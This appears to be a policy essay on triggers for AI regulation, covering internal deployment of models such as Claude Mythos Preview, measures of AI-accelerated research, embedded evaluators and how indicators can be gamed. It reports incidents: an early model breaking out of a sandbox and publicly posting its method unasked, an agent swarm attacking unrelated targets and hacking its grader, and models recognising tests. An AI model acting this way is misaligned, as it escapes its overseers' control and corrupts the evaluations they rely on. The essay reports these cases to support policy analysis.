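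Both changes may have been reasonable. The ability to replace one junior employee was only a rough sign of danger, and people learn more about risks as models improve. But a developer has the strongest motive to revise a threshold when a model is about to cross it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the revision fixes a flawed threshold or just avoids triggering it.

One protection would be to apply any weaker wording of a threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. The company could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't use a correction to release the model that prompted it.

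## Capabilities used inside the company before release

A developer can use a new model for its own work for weeks or months before releasing it. A rule triggered by release doesn't apply during that time, so if the model's first important use is to speed up AI research, the rule takes effect too late. In the month-by-month example, the developer released its model at month 4, but its staff could have been using the model to build a successor since month 0.

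In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and called internal deployment a key source of both benefits and risks. Less than a year later, Anthropic provided a well-documented example of such deployment.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
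|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic gives the model to a small group of partners | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone | 105 |

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before letting staff use it widely, according to the *System Card* (2026). The company had never done this before, and wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's computer systems.

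Tests showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them by itself. It was also the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic then limited the April release to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix its flaws first.

The weeks of internal use also carried risks. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Staff were already using this version, so the 24-hour review had not been enough to prevent such behaviour. Anthropic says its most effective training against unwanted actions came later.

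Anthropic's managers chose to restrict the model's release after seeing the test results. None of the company's capability thresholds caused the restriction, and Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it. A less cautious company, or one that needed revenue more, could have chosen differently.

The economic indicators in the main proposals gave no warning either. American unemployment was 4.3% in June, and in July Anthropic's own economist still saw no significant effect on the labour market. The employment gap for young workers had already passed 15% a year earlier, so nobody could have used it to detect this model's capabilities. Anthropic's valuation did rise sharply, from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, while its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion to $47 billion. Those figures showed that its products were selling well, but not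 that an unreleased model could break into operating systems.

### Testing before staff use a model

Developers can test a model before they finish training it. Anthropic saves versions of its models, called snapshots, during training. Trials with human volunteers take the longest, so for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its biology trials on an earlier snapshot and used quick automated tests to check that the final version had similar abilities. A law could require developers to test snapshots this way, and treat an unexpectedly strong snapshot as the trigger for stricter security and a longer review.

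Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. He would also let the government block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports both ideas on behalf of the AI Futures Project, but he expects disputes over individual decisions because nobody can yet assess these risks reliably.

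A long wait before any internal use would delay finding problems that people notice only by working with a model. Anthropic found weaknesses in its own safety procedures this way. A company could first give the model to a few safety researchers on isolated computers, then to the rest of its staff once the researchers finish.

A release-based rule can miss dangers other than faster research. In his September essay, Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that was grading its work. The grading suggests this happened in training or testing, before any customer was involved. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

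### What the rules require for internal use

California's SB 53 covers internal use but gives the state no power to stop it. Large developers must explain publicly how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. On a three-month schedule, the state might not have received a summary covering Claude Mythos Preview until 24 May, almost seven weeks after Anthropic announced the model publicly.

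Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, they are expected to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, but the full risk assessment is due only when the model goes on the European market. The Act may not apply at all to a model that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, which could include a model kept for AI research.

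The companies' own policies go somewhat further:

- Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety review before large internal deployments, as well as public launches, once a model reaches certain AI-research thresholds.
- OpenAI's framework covers important agents that only its staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems.
- Anthropic's regular risk reports cover an internal model if the company decides that it poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

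Anthropic's rule took effect on 24 February, the day its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. The risk report the company published that month covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so the public had no official account of Mythos Preview until 7 April.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A trigger could instead be based on how much AI speeds up progress, which is the effect that makes internal use so important. Anthropic's policy has such a threshold, which a model crosses if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. The company used several measures to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview had reached it.

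One was a survey of how much more productive the model made technical staff. The answers varied widely, with an average (geometric mean) of about 4 times. Anthropic estimated that this increased the pace of overall progress by less than 2 times, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. It thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. If progress rises as a fixed power *e* of productivity, those figures give

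40ᵉ = 2, so e ≈ 0.19

4ᵉ ≈ 1.3

On this assumption, staff who were four times as productive would make AI progress only about 30% faster. The result depends heavily on *e*, which nobody knows well. If *e* were 0.5, the same survey would mean that the pace had already doubled.

Anthropic also compared how fast its models' scores on a general capability index rose before and after a chosen date. Scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the date, depending on the date chosen. After interviewing the people involved, the company concluded that human researchers had made the crucial advances behind this apparent doubling without much help from AI. It calls the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive.

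A trigger based on this index would fire at least one generation late, because a new model's score reflects the help its developers had from earlier models, and its own contribution appears only in its successors' scores. Anthropic recognised the problem and relied mostly on its staff's daily experience, which suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was far from replacing senior researchers, though the company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools.

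### METR's reviews of the evidence

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on private evidence, including its internal monitoring and the survey of 16 employees. METR saw much of this material and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but judged that Anthropic's report didn't establish this.

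The survey had obvious weaknesses. The lowest possible answer to the most important question was "below 50%", so someone who saw a 45% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was impossible. Five employees gave higher answers at first, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR (2026) points out that one of the five never gave a direct answer, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

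METR's broader objection was that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers. People might still choose the direction while AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results. METR recommended watching earlier signs, such as how quickly training methods become more efficient and how much a company spends on each part of its research.

METR accepted the conclusion partly because the public had used Claude Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Outsiders can't provide such evidence about a model that only a company's staff can use. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for more than ten weeks.

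Anthropic's next report, in August, had a similar delay. It covered the company's models as of 15 July, a gap that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks would have been fine a year earlier but now seems long. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its main estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

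On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this 16 weeks after the date the Risk Report covered.

METR published its own study of Anthropic's acceleration the same day. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the pace had about doubled, because scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't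 explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

Whether this crosses the threshold depends partly on what has to double. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, as METR tentatively guesses, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the July version of Anthropic's policy as requiring that total progress double and that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met this threshold. In its share sale documents, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" it.

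### Google DeepMind's mixed evidence

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment, Decrypt reported.

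This is good evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve much faster. It also supports Anthropic's point that productivity and progress are different. But on 29 November The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have meant something broader than the October report did, since AI can contribute to every new model without speeding up progress. The situation could also have changed in a few weeks.

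Amodei, by contrast, wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. The two companies may be at different stages. A trigger could not rely on what executives say about recursive self-improvement, because they use the term for anything from routine help with code to full automation. A law would have to define a measure and require every developer to use it.

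### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could take these measurements while a company is still using a model privately. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. METR tried a temporary version of this arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

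In October, Anthropic announced an arrangement closer to permanent supervision, in which six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions instead.

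Anthropic can't veto these publications, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). This is an improvement on METR's spring review, which the company could have blocked entirely, though it didn't remove anything. Anthropic can still require redactions, as it did in the November study to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, but readers still have to trust its judgement on the most important points.

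OpenAI began a smaller programme in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, including during internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

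In September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

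The limits on publication need not delay a trigger. A law could require evaluators to tell a regulator in confidence as soon as a model crossed a threshold, and let them argue with the company about the public version afterwards. At present, evaluators cannot stop internal use, and no safeguard starts automatically when they find a problem.

### The 14-day wait and the training delay

If Anthropic's 14-day wait before capabilities research had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, it would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before the partners received the model. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei suggests for a law would have ended between 25 April and 25 May. Even the longest wait would have ended more than two weeks before the general release of Claude Fable 5, so a trigger at general release would have come too late to affect the research.

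Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what such waits would achieve if they continued throughout the acceleration:

| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumptions that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. A company might avoid much of the delay if it could keep using a slightly weaker model whose wait had already ended.

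Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The AI Futures Project estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime, so when training starts, Anthropic can use any better methods its staff and existing models have found.

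Amodei announced the postponement to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if the postponement barely delays the next model. The 14-day wait may be harder to verify, because the same model can help with safety research, product code and capabilities research in a single afternoon. METR's staff in Anthropic's offices are probably the only outsiders who could check whether the company keeps its promise.

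## Which readings can be checked, and which can be manipulated

Few outsiders can check Anthropic's 14-day wait, but anyone can look up last month's unemployment rate. This matters because people who would pay for a policy, or lose business to it, have a reason to dispute the indicator or to change it. There are three things to ask about any indicator:

- Can an outsider reproduce the reading?
- Who would gain by moving it?
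- Could they move it without changing the thing it stands for?

A developer can stay below a profit threshold by cutting its prices, which shares some of its gains with customers, or by moving profits to a sister company, which only lowers the profit it reports.

Goodhart's law is that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. Testing a trigger on historical data can't rule this out, because nobody had a reason to distort the old figures to influence the trigger.

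### Profits

Auditors check a large company's accounts, and executives who falsify them can go to prison. But accounting rules still allow companies some legitimate choices. In 2023 Alphabet began to assume that its servers would last six years instead of four, which cut its recorded costs that year by $3.9 billion. Assuming a shorter life would have lowered profits at first and raised them later.

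Under the Windfall Clause, a company could owe much less by moving profits between years, because the rate rises with profits. Suppose a company earns $600 billion one year and $1.8 trillion the next. Under the illustrative schedule, it would owe $4.8 billion and then $130.8 billion, a total of $135.6 billion. If its accountants could spread the same profits evenly, at $1.2 trillion a year, it would owe $10.8 billion each year, a total of $21.6 billion.

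A company could also pay inflated licence fees to another firm with the same owners that had not signed the clause. The contract could prevent this by counting the profits of every company under common control. Moving profits to a low-tax country would then not affect the clause, though it could still let the company avoid a national tax. Averaging profits over several years would remove most of the benefit of shifting them between years, but it would further delay a trigger that is already slow.

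### Unemployment

The American unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of roughly 60,000 households. The government publishes anonymised records from the survey, so outsiders can recalculate the rate and compare it with benefit claims and private payroll data. No company can easily change the rate, because in a labour force of 170 million, 0.1 percentage points is about 170,000 people.

A government has more power over the figure, and a reason to use it if a high reading would commit it to expensive payments. British governments changed the official count of people claiming unemployment benefits around 30 times in the 1980s and 1990s, and most changes lowered it. A government can also put pressure on the statisticians. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report and accused her, without offering evidence, of rigging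 the figures. The Bureau's staff kept producing the statistics in the usual way, but a trigger also depends on people believing the figure.

A law can fix the definition of unemployment it uses, so that a later change doesn't affect the trigger. Argentina had to pay more than a billion euros because of a contract that tried to do something similar for economic growth.

### Argentina's growth-linked securities

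In 2005 Argentina was restructuring about $94 billion of debt after a default. Some creditors thought its growth forecasts were too pessimistic, so it offered them securities that would pay extra if the economy did well. The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) describes the conditions for payment: output had to exceed a set level for the year, growth had to exceed a set rate, and total payments could not pass a cap. If they were met, investors would share 5% of the output above the set level.

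Argentina's own statistics agency, which came under the Ministry of Economy, measured the output. In 2014 it switched from 1993 prices and methods to a 2004 basis, which put economic growth in 2013 at 2.93%. The ministry said that payment required growth above 3.22%, so it paid nothing.

Both sides agreed that a change of method required an adjustment to the table of output levels in the contract. Argentina wanted to adjust the whole table once, which would leave its growth rates unchanged. The investors said the contract required a new calculation every year:

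adjusted level = original level × (output on the new basis / output on the 1993 basis)

When one compares two years, the figures on the new basis cancel out. The investors' version therefore comes to the same thing as asking whether growth on the 1993 basis exceeded 3.22%. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the restructuring as Argentina's finance secretary, calculated that the adjusted growth requirement was only about 1.38%. That implies growth of about 4.8% on the old basis:

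1.0322 × 1.0293 / 1.0138 ≈ 1.048

Outsiders couldn't look this up because the agency had stopped publishing figures on the 1993 basis. It had the data for the last quarter of 2013 but never released them in that form.

In April 2023 the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay holders of its GDP-linked securities €1.33 billion plus interest (39 Essex Chambers, *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities*, 2023). Argentina lost its appeal in June 2024, by which time the bill was €1.56 billion (Reuters, *Argentina loses appeal to overturn $1.7 bln bill in UK securities case*, 2024). The investors had waited more than nine years since the ministry refused to pay.

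The investors had also accused Argentina of measuring growth in bad faith, but the judge decided the case on the wording and did not rule on that accusation. Argentina had a respectable reason to change its method. The International Monetary Fund thought the old one overstated output and had been pressing for a change since 2011. A government can therefore save a great deal of money by making a change that statisticians recommend, and outsiders may never learn whether the savings affected when it made the change.

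The Court of Appeal mentions two remedies that economists suggested in 2004. A contract can use the figures available on a fixed date and ignore later revisions, or the government can keep calculating the old series until the contract ends. Either would suit an AI trigger based on growth, but an old method misses more new products over time. Switching from the 1993 basis to the 2004 basis raised Argentina's measured output by about 27%, not counting inflation. If AI changes the economy quickly, an old method could become misleading within a few years.

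### Employers' reasons for layoffs

Outsiders can count lost jobs but can't observe the reason for them. A company that wants to impress investors can credit AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, and one that fears bad publicity can blame the economy for layoffs that AI caused.

In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to the notices that companies must file before large layoffs, to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. A company that ticks it must name the technology. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices over the next year or so ticked it, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

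By contrast, Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers nationwide cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same part of 2025. These figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and tracks announced cuts. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so if the 2026 AI-related cuts had been spread evenly, more than 8,000 would have been there.

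Some of the difference comes from the form. New York never amended the underlying law, so employers can't be sure whether they have to answer the form's question about AI, or whether AI must be the only cause. The notices also leave out small firms and most small layoffs, because they apply to businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state, and to closings or mass layoffs that affect at least 25 people (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). A firm that just stops hiring doesn't have to file anything.

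The national count may be too high. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data didn't support the employers' explanation. The count is also erratic. Challenger's chief revenue officer told Giella that AI was back "in a big way" in November after three quiet months. Companies are unlikely to have stopped replacing people with AI for three months and then started again, so their announcements seem to change faster than the way they work.

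Attaching a policy to these reports would give employers more reason to shade them. One of the bills introduced in New York in 2026 would give workers displaced by AI 90 days of continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining. An employer that broke the rules could owe back pay and, for wilful violations, fines of up to $10,000 a day. Suppose it lays off 500 people who earn $60,000 a year. Ninety days of wages would cost about $7.4 million. If it hides AI's role and the state catches it, it owes the same wages plus $900,000, assuming the maximum fine for 90 days. Hiding AI's role would pay unless the chance of getting caught were above 89%:

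7.4 / (7.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.89

The employer could also lose state grants, which would lower that figure, but proving why a company cut a job would still be hard.

From July 2027, a new California law will require employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs, with quarterly statewide summaries. It doesn't change the penalties for breaking the notice rules (Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*). A bill in Congress would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Researchers could use these reports to find employers worth studying, then check payroll records to see which jobs disappeared. But the reports would be a much worse trigger for payments than the plain unemployment rate.

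### Tests of dangerous abilities

Unlike a layoff, an AI test can be repeated by an outsider who has the same model and questions. But developers control most of the test conditions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers' own safety frameworks set out which abilities they test, and how and when. The Forum is an industry body founded by leading developers. A developer could test an early version of a model and release a stronger one. It may also have good reasons to keep some questions secret, such as those about biological weapons.

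A model's score also depends heavily on how much effort testers put into raising it. They can give the model better tools, improve its instructions and let it work longer on each problem. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for agents that received little of this work and agents that received a lot. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could stop trying to improve the score.

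A high score is better evidence than a low one. A model that breaks into a secure computer has the ability to do so, but a model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools. Companies rely heavily on low scores, because they justify releasing models partly by arguing that the risk can't exceed some limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that tests that can support this argument are running out.

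Scores can also be too high, because test questions get into the text that developers use for training. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a 200-question test, but has memorised the answers to 50 of the questions. It will score about 70%:

(50 + 0.6 × 150) / 200 = 0.70

With a threshold of 65%, the trigger would produce a false alarm. Leaked questions also give a developer an excuse to dismiss a genuine high score. New questions avoid this problem. So do unsolved ones, which the LessWrong post suggests using, because no model can memorise a solution that nobody has found. But a model that fails to solve a famous mathematical problem could still be dangerous, so such a failure is poor evidence that the model is safe.

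Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in a test may differ from their behaviour in use.

### Loss and computing power

Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the loss figures behind Pachocki's proposal for common limits, because the company measured them on private code. Publishing the code would let others check the result, but the code could then leak into training data and make the loss misleadingly low. An independent body could solve this by keeping a test text secret and running every company's models on it. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset.

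Companies may not want outsiders to know the results. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish its figures because they gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, and Kaplan says labs rarely share such data.

A developer near a loss limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite. A less obvious version would do almost as well. Suppose tokens with a Z make up 0.1% of the test, and the model gives each of them a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. They would add about 0.05 to the average loss:

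0.001 × 50 = 0.05

A model that would otherwise score 0.70 would then score 0.75, which is worth nearly four months of progress at the 2026 rate.

Auditors would probably catch this trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Harder cases might involve no cheating. For example, a company could train its models to predict several tokens at once because that worked better, and the usual measure might then no longer give a fair comparison. An auditor would have to decide whether the company had gamed the limit, improved its methods, or done both.

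Computing power is easier to verify, because an inspector can calculate it in two independent ways. For a standard language model, the number of operations in training is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters, which are mostly its weights, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector could check this total against the hardware. For example, 20,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 26 days to reach it. If the company's records showed the chips running for 60 days, the company would have to explain the other 34.

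A company could still leave something out of its count, such as reinforcement learning or the larger model that wrote some of the training text. A precise law could include these, but even a correct figure would become a less reliable measure of ability each year as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year (an illustrative rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. That would put it far below California's threshold even if the company reported its computing power correctly.

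### Making manipulation harder

Outside testers can repeat a company's measurements and look for abilities it missed. To do this, they need the version of the model without safety filters and enough time to improve the tools it uses. It also matters who hires them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning the testers and charging the developers. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have unusually good access, but the companies agreed to it voluntarily.

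Penalties work best where someone can prove that a report was false. A company that hides half of its chips has broken a clear rule, and investigators can use its electricity bills as evidence. Weak testing is harder to punish, because a company that made only a modest effort to test its model can say it did its best. A law could require a minimum effort, such as a set number of attempts per task, and punish companies that don't meet it.

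Using several indicators together makes it harder to manipulate the result, but only if the law combines them sensibly. Suppose a law uses three indicators. When there is no danger, each has a 10% chance of crossing its threshold anyway, and when there is danger, each has a 20% chance of staying below it. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Indicators that must cross | False alarms | Misses | Readings a company must suppress to block the trigger if all three would cross |
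|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 1% | 3 |
| Any two | 3% | 10% | 2 |
| All three | 0.1% | 49% | 1 |

A trigger that requires all three readings is the easiest for a company to block, because the company only has to suppress the reading it controls most easily. The World Bank's pandemic bonds also required every condition to be met, and the last condition delayed the payout even without manipulation. Requiring two of the three readings is a reasonable compromise. But if one developer supplied all three, their errors wouldn't be independent, so at least two should come from different sources.

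### Automatic rules and human discretion

An independent panel with the power to declare a threshold crossed could deal with tricks that legislators didn't foresee. Its members could notice that a model was avoiding the letter Z without needing a rule about that letter. The World Bank's pandemic fund offers some evidence for discretion, because its steering body could send cash to an Ebola outbreak when the bonds' formula paid nothing.

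Leaving the decision to a committee also has problems. The committee that dates American recessions is respected and independent, but it typically takes about six months to announce that one has begun. A panel on AI would also need experts, many of whom have worked for the developers or own shares in them. It would face the heaviest lobbying when a valuable model was close to a threshold.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a more basic argument for automatic rules in 1977. A government may sincerely promise not to build flood defences for people who settle on a flood plain, but once enough of them have built houses there, protecting them becomes the sensible choice. People who foresee this will ignore the promise and build. Similarly, a developer might spend billions on a model likely to cross a safety threshold, expecting that a panel would hesitate to waste the investment.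 An automatic rule makes this gamble less attractive, provided the legislature can't easily repeal it.

A law could combine the two by starting the safeguard automatically when the indicators crossed their thresholds, and letting the panel start it earlier if it found that a company had manipulated a reading or that the tests had missed a danger. Suppressing a reading would be less useful, because the panel could act anyway. Lobbying the panel for an exemption would be pointless, because it couldn't cancel an automatic trigger. False alarms would be more common, so the safeguard would need an end date or a clear way for the developer to show that the model was safe.

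Deciding when to start income support requires less judgement. The unemployment rate is hard to manipulate, an unneeded payment does limited harm, and a panel would mainly add delay. A fixed rule could start the payments, and a panel could decide only what happens if the government changes the definition of unemployment or fails to publish the rate.

The table compares the main indicators apart from market prices, which anyone can look up but a wealthy trader might be able to move.

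| Indicator | Can an outsider check it? | Who could move it without changing what it stands for? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company profits | Partly, through audited accounts | The company, by shifting profits between years or related firms | Months, and up to about 18 under the Windfall Clause |
| Unemployment rate | Yes, from published survey records | The government, by changing the definition or pressuring the agency | About one month |
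| Economic growth | Partly, because the result depends on the method | The government, by choosing when and how to change the method | Months, with revisions for years |
| Employers' reasons for layoffs | No | Any employer | Little where employers must give notice, but California's summaries will be quarterly |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | High scores are fairly easy to confirm; low scores need full access and a lot of effort | The developer, through its choice of tests, effort and timing | Days for automated tests, longer for trials with people |
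| Pretraining loss | Only if an independent body holds the test text | The developer, by making the model worse at predicting selected text | Almost none, since developers can measure it during training |
| Training compute | Yes, with access to chip records | The developer, by leaving out parts of the training | None, since developers know it roughly before training |

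## Market prices and prediction markets as triggers

A share price depends on the profits investors expect, so it can rise years before the profits arrive. Suppose investors learn that a company will earn $100 billion a year, starting in five years. If they discount future money at 10% a year, those profits are worth about $683 billion today:

(100 / 0.10) / 1.1⁴ ≈ 683

A trigger based on the company's value could fire on the day investors heard the news, while one based on profit could not fire until the company published its accounts for the fifth year.

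Anthropic's value more than doubled between February and May 2026, to $965 billion. On 19 November, its first day on the stock market, the company closed at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The unemployment rate fell between June and November, so a valuation trigger could have fired while the rate was moving further from an unemployment trigger's threshold.

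Legislators could also use long-term interest rates or the odds in prediction markets. All three indicators depend on what traders believe, and traders can be wrong.

### AI valuations in late 2026

Valuations also move for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, erasing more than $2.5 trillion in market value. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) attributes the fall to doubts about whether AI spending could last and to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned. Nvidia had just reported its first quarter with more than $100 billion in revenue. When the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the shares jumped 33% in a day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, 2026). They fell 8.3% on 4 December amid worries about returns on AI investment and OpenAI's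 revenue targets (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off*, 2026).

These figures put Nvidia's peak market value above $5.2 trillion. A trigger set at $5 trillion would have fired by 6 October, and six weeks later the company was worth little more than half its peak. On 5 November, during that fall, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A government that relaxed its safeguards when the share price dropped would have done so while at least one measure of AI progress was accelerating.

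Anthropic's value was almost as unsteady. Its shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed the next day at $88.91, or about $1.6 trillion. OpenAI has no daily share price, so its value depends on occasional private deals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. A company that negotiates its own valuation could delay a deal that would trigger a tax.

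A law could use a six-month average price, so that one bad week would have little effect. But the average would lag a steady rise by about three months, and the trigger would still give a false alarm in a bubble, because bubbles can last for years.

### Why rapid growth or catastrophe should raise interest rates

Long-term interest rates reflect expectations about the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that rates should rise if investors expect AI to make people much richer, and also if they expect it to kill everyone:

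1. An extra $1,000 is worth more to people when they are poor than when they are rich.
2. People who expect to be much richer in ten years therefore have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow.
3. People who expect to be dead in ten years also have little reason to save.
4. In both cases there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, so borrowers have to offer higher interest.

The simplest version of the theory gives the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) as

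r = ρ + g / σ

Here ρ measures impatience and includes the yearly chance of dying, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to let consumption vary over time. Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but people saw a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 7%.

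The theory has some support in past data. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and long-term forecasts for as many as 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher where people expected faster growth. But growth in those countries varied by only a few percentage points, so we can't tell from this data how rates would respond if investors expected 30% growth.

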